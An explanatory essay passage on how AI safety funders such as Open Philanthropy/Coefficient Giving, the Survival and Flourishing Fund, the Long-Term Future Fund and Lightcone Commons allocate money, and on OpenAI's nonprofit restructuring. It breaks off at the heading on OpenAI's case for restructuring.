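A funder that ranked every cause by estimates like these would give all its money to the cause with the most extravagant estimate. Open Philanthropy tried to avoid this through worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among causes that look promising under different moral and factual outlooks.

Karnofsky used chickens to illustrate the difficulty. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 good years for hens. The malaria charity needs about $100 to save one year of human life, so someone who values hen years and human years equally should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good. Someone who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen year should still prefer the campaigns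 by a factor of 100. Someone who thinks chickens do not matter should give the campaigns nothing, and more research on cages would not settle which of these views is right.

Karnofsky's main practical argument against giving everything to the most plausible outlook was that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as AI safety, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good once a funder had paid for the best opportunities.

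Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Suppose one share of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 in the best one, and ten shares in the same worldview do only twice as much good as one. Putting all ten shares in the best worldview then does 10 units of good, while putting one in each does 5 + 9 = 14. Here, concentrating the money would be better only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for spreading money fails for anyone who thinks one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

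Diversification helps even more if the estimates are far off. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is actually worth 1,000 units per share, and nobody knows which. A funder that put all its money into one worldview at random would have a one-in-ten chance of getting 2,000 units, an expected value of about 200, while a funder that spread its money across all ten would be certain to get more than 1,000.

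The division also caps the loss from a mistaken estimate. If a funder with $1 billion reserves 40% for catastrophic risks, and its estimates for AI safety turn out to be a thousand times too high, it can waste at most $400 million. The other $600 million still goes to causes such as malaria and animal welfare. But the division doesn't improve choices within the $400 million. And if the high estimates are right, the funder spends 60% of its money on less valuable work.

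Karnofsky added an argument from fairness. People with different values might agree, before knowing which of them would become rich, that whoever did should spend some money on everyone's favourite causes. On his assumptions, the rich person would achieve half as much by their own standards, but the others would achieve far more by theirs.

None of this determines how large each share should be. In 2016 Karnofsky had no detailed method for choosing the shares. Two years later, Open Philanthropy considered treating worldviews as people who could make deals with one another, but thought that choosing the shares would still take many "deep judgment calls". Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It says the organisation generally allocates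 money by how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula, and accepts that its giving won't do the most good by any single standard.

The staff recommend how to divide the money among causes, and the donors decide whether to follow the recommendation. Good Ventures is by far the largest donor, so Tuna and Moskovitz have more influence over the result than anyone else. A donor convinced that AI matters most can fund only AI safety.

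### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, 60 times its grant to MIRI six months earlier. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, founded in 2015, that mostly did research to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the terms as $10 million a year for three years, with no shares in return. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

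OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this proposal because it mainly wanted a partnership. It thought that a few leading developers would largely determine whether people could do effective safety research, and that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred staying close to an important developer, where it could respond to events, over betting on a particular line of research.

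Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on value alignment, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible, because it thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement but would not be surprised if one arose.

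The grant to OpenAI fitted the neglectedness criterion rather badly, because OpenAI had other substantial funding. Open Philanthropy counted that other funding in the grant's favour, because an organisation that got most of its money from one funder might become accountable mainly to that funder.

The personal ties behind the OpenAI grant were unusually close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant, but it had also consulted its technical advisers about it. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that he and Tuna approved the recommendations investigators made in 2016, and the published case for the OpenAI grant does not mention anyone recusing themselves.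 Disclosure let readers take the ties into account, but it was a weaker safeguard than having people without such ties make the decision.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was still a leading developer. It was clearly right about OpenAI's importance. It is much harder to tell whether the grant did any good, and effective altruists have argued about that for years.

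Critics think the $30 million grant to OpenAI may have helped a company that made the race to build powerful AI more dangerous. Defenders reply that OpenAI had much larger pledges from other donors and that, without the grant, it would still have existed and would most likely have gone to investors sooner. The critics answer that AI breakthroughs depend partly on luck and on how many expensive experiments a laboratory can afford, so even that amount might have made a difference. Defenders also believe that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, though they concede that one board member's influence is hard to establish.

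The grant's defenders seem right that OpenAI would have existed without it. But Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by the influence it would bring, so the lack of a clear example of that influence is a serious weakness in the case for it. Informed people still disagree about whether the grant did more good than harm, and a donor using a formula that allows only for success or failure would not have been prepared for that outcome.

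### Larger and faster grants

Coefficient Giving now finds many of its AI safety projects through requests for proposals, public calls that list the kinds of work it wants to fund. For the call on technical research, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* explained the dangers applicants' work might address and asked them to begin with an expression of interest. Other calls have covered AI governance and work to increase the number of capable people in the field, including training.

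The technical call helped raise Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 spending went to more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each. In the letter, published in March, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. By September, the organisation expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together.

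Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026.

Coefficient Giving also decides much faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for his institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Before a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, one programme officer had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans.

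Coefficient Giving defends the change mainly on the grounds that transformative AI might arrive soon. It also expects many new donors, and organisations need time to hire before they can use that money well. This fits the last-dollar comparison, because if much more money is coming, funders will eventually fund ideas further down their lists, so their last dollar will do less good and more of today's proposals will be worth funding.

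Berger wants his staff to pay somewhat less attention to such comparisons. Many of their best grants far exceeded the minimum standard, but only after someone had recruited a founder or helped create the organisation. A funder that only ranked the proposals it received would have missed them.

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, is an attempt to find such founders. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes a public call for ambitious AI safety initiatives, supported by talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

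| Level | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Testing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Starting with an exceptional team, or expanding one with a strong record |

A founder can begin with a small grant and apply for more within a few months, so Coefficient Giving can learn something before it commits a large sum. It wants a convincing account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk, but warns founders that avoiding a catastrophe is "nearly impossible to measure". It can, however, observe early on whether they hire well and attract interest.

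The best candidates make a short pitch to staff, who aim to decide quickly. Coefficient Giving does not promise to answer everyone. It automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated or are not directly about catastrophic risks from AI. It will consider public benefit corporations if their work has a charitable purpose, but does not expect to fund other for-profit companies.

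### What it publishes about failures

Coefficient Giving has been fairly open about its strategic mistakes. Berger admitted in his letter that its technical AI safety team started slowly and that people who expected rapid AI progress made much better predictions than he did. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he acknowledged that the world had responded poorly to COVID-19 and that most necessary reforms had still not happened, although pandemic preparedness was one of the organisation's long-standing causes.

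Coefficient Giving is less open about particular AI grants that failed. Berger's letter names no AI safety grant that went badly, although the funder expects most of its bets to fail. The letter does describe a success. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme. The first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger also discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December. A list of disappointing grants, with the original reasons for making them, would help outsiders tell good judgement from luck.

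### Judging the funder's judgement

Berger told Semafor that the early AI bets had "aged really well" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The progress of AI since 2016 supports Karnofsky's view that the subject would become very important. But it is much weaker evidence that the grants reduced the danger, because AI would have advanced with or without them.

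Berger's better example is Redwood Research, a grantee that OpenAI asked to help analyse an attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He argues that independent expertise of this kind would not exist without philanthropy. The case shows that a grantee developed skills that a leading company needed, but not how much risk the grantee removed. Probably nothing could put a figure on that, so a donor who insists on one has good reason to give elsewhere.

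Another objection is that the method depends on trusting a small number of people. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. This suits hits-based giving, since a committee that had to agree would probably reject most unusual ideas, but it also makes friendships and shared assumptions more likely to distort decisions. Coefficient Giving argues that the grantmakers who know most about each proposal should make the decisions, and that slow investigations waste scarce staff time. That argument is reasonable for small grants, but when a grant is worth tens of millions of dollars, a review by someone outside the field's social circle would cost very little by comparison.

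Coefficient Giving's size also affects what other people propose. Open Philanthropy found that its willingness to fund a cause strongly influenced which opportunities it saw. Researchers who need money have an obvious reason to choose topics the largest funder likes, even if nobody tells them to. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a job board that Coefficient Giving recommends to newcomers. Campos and Schiff report a criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture", and partly blame an intellectual culture that formed around MIRI. That culture is older than Open Philanthropy, but a dominant funder with similar assumptions could easily reinforce it.

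The funder replies that its staff and grantees often disagree, and Open Philanthropy denied having an "institutional view" on AI. It spreads its AI grants across several theories of how to prevent a disaster. Berger has warned his staff against treating grantees like subcontractors carrying out the funder's plan. He also told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but that neither voters nor markets would pay for, and that AI safety was such a cause ten years ago. This is a good argument for letting donors act on unpopular beliefs, but not for having a whole field depend so heavily on one organisation's beliefs.

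Coefficient Giving is trying to attract donors other than Moskovitz. In 2025, these donors provided just over $200 million, more than double their total from the year before, of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes. Their money makes it less dependent on the Moskovitz fortune, but if they follow its advice on where to give, the same staff still choose which AI safety groups receive funding.

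## Funds that rely on panels of evaluators

At Coefficient Giving, two people can usually approve an AI safety grant. Several smaller funders instead consult a panel of evaluators who rate applications and recommend grants. A panel can catch one person's mistakes, but it needs a rule for handling disagreement. Different rules can turn the same opinions into quite different grants, and results usually cannot be measured well enough to show which evaluators were right.

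### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, organised about $152 million in gifts and grants between 2019 and 2025, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because evaluators and funders can simulate many ways of delegating decisions before they commit money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

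Evaluators in the S-process state each application's marginal value, meaning how much good each additional dollar would do, rather than giving it a single score. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. For example, a group that wants to hire two people might make excellent use of its first $200,000 but have little use for another $200,000.

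Funders rate the evaluators in much the same way. A funder might want one evaluator to direct the first $1 million but prefer someone else's judgement after that. These ratings determine how much money each evaluator can direct.

The algorithm then gives the evaluators turns. At each turn, it assigns some of one evaluator's budget to the organisation where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the others have already assigned. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their figures, and the algorithm runs again. The funders make the final decision.

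Suppose a funder has $400,000 and two evaluators, Maya and Ben. The funder values the first $100,000 Maya directs at 10 and the second at 5. It values the first $100,000 Ben directs at 8, the second at 7 and the third at 6. The four highest values are 10, 8, 7 and 6, so Maya directs $100,000 and Ben directs $300,000.

They have applications from a research laboratory, a training course and the makers of a television drama about AI. Maya loves the drama, and Ben thinks it is worthless:

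| Use of the money | Maya | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first $100,000 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Laboratory, second $100,000 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Course, first $100,000 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Course, second $100,000 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Drama, first $100,000 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Drama, second $100,000 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A fund that followed the average would give $200,000 each to the laboratory and the course, and nothing to the drama. Under the S-process, Maya's $100,000 goes to the drama, even though Ben directs three quarters of the budget. Ben's money goes first to the laboratory (9), then to the course (8), and then to the laboratory again (7).

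The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluation process suits hits-based giving. The fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes it as designed to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over those that every evaluator is excited to fund.

It is less suitable when a project might do harm. Ben's zero has the same effect whether he thinks the drama is a waste of money or fears that it would turn the public against AI safety. Suppose six evaluators each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, while the chance that a majority do is less than one in 10,000. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one will act on a mistake, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Discussion among the evaluators and the funder's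 final check should both reduce the risk.

Taking turns also gives evaluators a reason to misreport their views. An evaluator who wants the laboratory funded, but expects Ben to pay for it, can understate its value and save the money for a personal favourite.

Evaluators in the S-process don't have to agree with each other, but a funder must still trust them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nine of the 2025 round's twelve evaluators by name. Two of the four named on the Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. That December, the fund offered to match donations to MIRI. This shows how close evaluators can be to applicants, though it does not mean that either of them judged MIRI's application. The round also had a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track with their own evaluators, which probably widened the range of opinion.

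### Voting at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from the public, and its managers decided together how to spend them. It started in 2017 as part of EA Funds, which runs several funds for effective altruists, and became known for small grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes a round of 21 grants worth $875,150, which the managers chose through "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". Independent votes reveal disagreements that people might keep to themselves in a meeting, and discussion gives a manager with special knowledge a chance to persuade the others.

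The fund also had a bar, a minimum standard that a grant had to meet. The right level depends on how much money is available. If a fund has $1 million and twenty decent applications for $100,000 each, it should set the bar so that ten pass. If another $700,000 arrives, seven more can pass. In the April 2019 round, a donation of about $715,000 came in unexpectedly after applications had closed. Rather than just lower the bar, the managers reopened applications for two weeks, which gave them more projects to choose from.

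A minimum average score would have blocked funding for the television drama in the example unless Maya could persuade Ben. This rule protects a fund from one person's mistakes, but the score then partly measures how much the managers agree.

The fund published reasons for many of its early grants. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) explains that, with a few exceptions, the manager most excited about a grant wrote the summary. Donors therefore got the case for a grant from its strongest supporter and could learn less about the other managers' doubts. The fund later became harder to follow. When its chair stepped down, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into its operations at the time.

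Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid because the fund deliberately chose managers who spent most of their time working in the field, so they understood the work but were also likely to know the applicants. In 2019, one manager told a donor that the procedure for handling conflicts was relatively informal, and expected a more formal policy by the next round.

The fund also had close ties to other funders. Its chair joined the staff of Open Philanthropy, which had supported EA Funds, and *EA Funds organisational update* announced that the chair would step down as part of a plan to separate the two organisations. In 2021, the fund applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). A grant from one panel to another is a sign of trust, but not independent evidence that either has chosen its grants well.

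### An evaluation of the evaluators

Giving What We Can encourages people to donate to effective charities. It relies on other organisations to find good grants, so it began to evaluate those organisations. Its report *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommends the Long-Term Future Fund to donors. Giving What We Can found that the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to use much more money. It also knew of no clearly better way to donate to reduce global catastrophic risks. But it thought the fund needed to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster, because applications had grown more quickly than the fund's capacity to handle them.

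Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. It had conflicts of interest and little expertise in catastrophic risk. It also had access to only some of the relevant information, partly because the fund had never been set up for an outside evaluation.

Giving What We Can also wanted to know whether the next dollar would do more good at the Long-Term Future Fund or at a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that it could not tell because experts often disagreed about whether a grant was good or bad, and the field had no generally accepted measures of success. He thought Longview had the better process but did not conclude that its grants did more good. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that would otherwise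 go unfunded, and its published writing about its grants seemed more even-handed. Giving What We Can recommended both funds and split its own fund's money equally between them.

The recommendation was reasonable for a donor who had already decided to give to this cause. However, it was based on the quality of the process and the lack of a better option, and neither shows that the grants made a catastrophe less likely.

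Giving What We Can listed the fund among its next priorities for a new evaluation in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), but the fund closed in August 2026 before the evaluation took place. Longview is closing its fund too. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, and only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation. It plans more evaluations in early 2027. For now, Giving What We Can, the main organisation that evaluates such funds, does not recommend any AI safety fund.

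### Grading old grants

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what had become of the fund's money. He looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each of them on Google and on two forums popular in the field, and compared what he found with what he thought the grant was meant to achieve. He did not grade five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. His results for the other 23 were:

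| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. If the six grants with unclear outcomes also succeeded, the total would be 17 (74%). Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants than to the share of grants that succeeded. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks.

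The two grades that Sempere explained in public show how much judgement they required. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere graded this grant more successful than expected, but noted that it was still uncertain whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly. He judged a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow to be as successful as expected, based largely on what the centre's organiser told him.

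Sempere graded projects against expectations, so even a perfect score would not show that the projects had made AI safer. The fund might have expected too little, or a project might have achieved its aims without affecting the risk. He also did not check what happened to applicants the fund had rejected. If they did just as well without its money, the managers' choices added little.

The exercise was still useful, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done it. He noticed that recipients who had previously done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do much better. He also found that some recipients who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of his grades private, which prevented donors from checking them, because a public failure might hurt people who had taken a sensible risk, and a mistaken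 grade would be worse still.

### Why the fund closed

By 2026, other funders were making many of the small AI safety grants that had once been the fund's speciality. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the managers explained that they had other valuable work to do, and that full-time grantmaking leaves little time to understand any subject deeply. Some of the grants this manager was most excited about had also created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies, and for work close to policy.

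The fund's managers chose not to hand its name to a new team. They thought its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so their successors should earn their own reputation. The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and aims to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

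The old fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside about $0.9 million for its successor and planned to distribute the rest itself, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Oliver Habryka. Habryka was one of the fund's managers, so Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader approved of the waiver but objected that fees were the smaller problem, because the field is so small that much of the money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people giving it out.

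### Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform based on the S-process but open to more funders. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund and specify how much each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can also rank projects, or rank evaluators and let them decide. Nobody has to read every application, and nobody can block a grant that another funder wants to make.

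People who want to fund the same project no longer need to take turns, because they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder is giving away $8 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another is giving away $2 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 by budget, so the first pays $80,000 and the second pays $20,000. The second also pays the remaining $50,000 alone. This partly solves a common problem in philanthropy, where each donor hopes somebody else will pay for a popular project first. A funder could still leave a project off the list and hope the others pay for it.

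Evaluators receive 2% of the funding allocated to them, and the platform charges another 3%. If funders let an evaluator direct $1 million, they pay the evaluator $20,000 and the platform $30,000 on top of the grants. Paying evaluators should attract people who would otherwise be too busy, since the work takes at least 40 to 50 hours initially and another 20 to 30 each round. But evaluators' pay depends on how much money funders trust them to direct, so they earn the same amount whether the grants succeed or fail, and would earn nothing by persuading a funder that no project is good enough.

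Funders can stop trusting an evaluator who chooses badly, but they may not learn of the bad choices for a long time. Habryka hopes to distribute about $20 million every three months. At that rate, if results take two years to appear, as Sempere assumed, the platform would distribute another $160 million over eight more rounds before anyone could properly judge the first.

The platform also lets a funder give chosen individuals a budget for immediate grants. This is known as regranting, and the FTX Future Fund had used it earlier. If a regranter gives a project $10,000 and the project wins money in the next round, the $10,000 goes back into the regranter's budget. Projects get money faster, but regranters are rewarded for predicting what the panel will like a few months later, which tests agreement among evaluators much more than it tests benefit.

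Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, calls the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea. Mowshowitz has relevant experience from taking part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but is also one of the new platform's paid evaluators.

### The first round and the risk of a crash

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka expected funders to give between $15 million and $25 million. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on what the round funded. The report shows what the evaluators and funders preferred, but it is too early to tell how well the projects will do.

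The round's funding depended on several wealthy people. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave at least $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and most of the rest was due to come from the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) and two anonymous donors. The pledges from donors other than Tallinn came to about $14.3 million. If they had all fallen by a third, they would have totalled about $9.5 million, too little to meet Tallinn's condition.

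This could happen if the funders' wealth depends on the same industry. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote a list of questions for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026 and published it in November with comments from about five people. The first question in Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, is how likely leading AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported that Claude put the chance at 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, the OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at AI companies are all heavily exposed to AI.

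If Chen is right, adding funders protects a platform less than it seems to, because they may all have to cut their giving in the same year. Those cuts seem likely to matter even if AI has stalled, because a crash might delay dangerous AI without preventing it, and research groups that had to lay off staff would find it hard to rebuild in time. One commenter thought the cuts might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be worth less in that case.

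### Shared assumptions and untested predictions

Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. Suppose seven evaluators estimate the value of a grant, and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.6, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the average, a measure of how far it tends to be from the truth, is then

0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.66

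times the variance of a single estimate. With unrelated errors, two evaluators would bring it down to 0.5. Seven like-minded people can therefore be less informative than two people who think differently.

Nobody knows the real correlation among AI safety evaluators, but there are reasons to think it is high. Habryka named seven confirmed evaluators for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Two of them, Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote a book together. Habryka and Caleb Parikh both managed the Long-Term Future Fund, and Soares and Mowshowitz were both evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. The pool is also small. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this work.

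The same people often disagree in public, and Lightcone Commons encourages them to record their debates for funders to watch. But before evaluators open an application, they can see star ratings from the platform's staff, and by default they can also see each other's rankings. This saves time and helps evaluators learn from each other, but makes their judgements less independent.

There is very little evidence on how well evaluators predict success. Sempere's grades are probably the best evidence available for the Long-Term Future Fund, but he did not compare them with the managers' votes, so they do not show whether the grants the managers liked most did best. Townsend found a more direct test in an older grant for which Longview had made specific forecasts. The recipient did at least as well as the forecasts implied. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Longview told him it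 now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant.

The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares grantmaking to venture capital, as Karnofsky did. But grantmakers have no equivalent of the share price from which investors eventually learn whether they chose well.

A fund could learn more if its evaluators wrote down, before each grant, how likely the project was to reach some visible goal, such as publishing a paper or hiring a team. It could then follow up with the applicants it narrowly rejected as well as those it narrowly accepted. If both groups did equally well, either the money made little difference or the evaluators could not tell the applicants apart. A small fund might need several years to collect enough close cases.

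AI could make part of the evaluation cheaper. A commenter on Chen's questions said that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting, and Lightcone Commons already gives its evaluators AI tools and a generous budget for using them. A fund could ask a model to predict which applicants will reach their goals, then compare its track record with the panel's.

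## OpenAI's charitable mission and its restructuring

The OpenAI Foundation, now among the largest funders of AI safety, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop advanced AI. In 2019 it became the parent of a company that develops AI, and in October 2025 it exchanged its rights to the company's profits for a large shareholding. It has since begun to make grants on a large scale.

OpenAI's charitable purpose has changed much less than its activities. Its certificate of incorporation gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The purpose makes clear who should benefit but not how OpenAI should achieve this, which people have argued about ever since.

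### From laboratory to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, worried that Google would build AGI first and would answer to its shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of academics, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, collected many of the founders' early statements in an open letter. In one from 2017, Altman explained that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions "to benefit shareholders". Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million.

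The founders thought they could influence AGI only by working at the frontier of research, but they treated building it as a means to an end. In its Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first. The mission could therefore require OpenAI to give up its main activity.

By 2018 OpenAI's board had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and offer employees a financial stake. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier.

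Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For example, if an investor put in $10 million under a 20-times cap and the stake earned $1 billion, the investor would keep $200 million and the nonprofit would get the other $800 million.

The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary through an entity it wholly owned. Investors and employees agreed that the mission took precedence over profit, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit kept the right to govern AGI, so Microsoft, the main investor, had no claim to it.

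In November 2023, the board used its control to remove Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him, and he soon returned. OpenAI then added five independent directors and adopted a stronger policy on conflicts of interest. The episode suggests that the nonprofit had real legal power over the company but found it hard to use against its employees' wishes.

### Assets that must stay with their purpose

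A charity generally has to use its assets for the purpose it received them for, even if another purpose would also do good. If donors give land to a charity that protects forests, its trustees cannot simply sell the land to build a hospital. *Not For Private Gain* cites *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which a Delaware court held that people who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the foundation's assets.

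A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, so state attorneys general enforce its legal duties on the public's behalf. Delaware is involved because OpenAI is incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated.

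A private person has a much harder time enforcing a charity's purpose. Musk asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, and the attorney general refused. The office also said that the IRS decides whether OpenAI deserves its federal tax exemption. OpenAI could therefore keep its 501(c)(3) status and still breach its duty to use its assets for AGI that benefits humanity.

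### The plan to give up control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would receive shares and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science.

In an April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain asked the two attorneys general to stop this. The signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, all Nobel laureates. They argued that control over a leading AI developer was worth more to the mission than any sum of money, because the nonprofit could never buy comparable influence elsewhere. They asked readers to imagine that a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology had controlled the Manhattan Project and sold it in 1943 to pay for other good causes that would not make nuclear weapons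 any safer.

OpenAI's main reason for the plan was that investors wanted a simpler financial structure. The coalition accepted that the profit caps might put investors off but saw no reason why removing them should also mean removing the nonprofit's control. It proved right, since OpenAI eventually dropped the caps and kept a form of nonprofit control.

The coalition also questioned whether the mission required OpenAI to stay ahead of its competitors. It argued that winning the race would help humanity only if OpenAI behaved better than whoever would otherwise win. Its letter gave reasons to doubt this, including reports of shortened safety tests and a broken promise to devote 20% of OpenAI's computing power to the team working on AGI safety. The coalition added that if OpenAI was worried about China, it could offer its staff and computers to another American developer, which would also be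 in the spirit of its Charter.

*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, and opposes a later plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Altman's removal might count as such evidence, but his quick return supports Weissman's point.

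### OpenAI's case for restructuring

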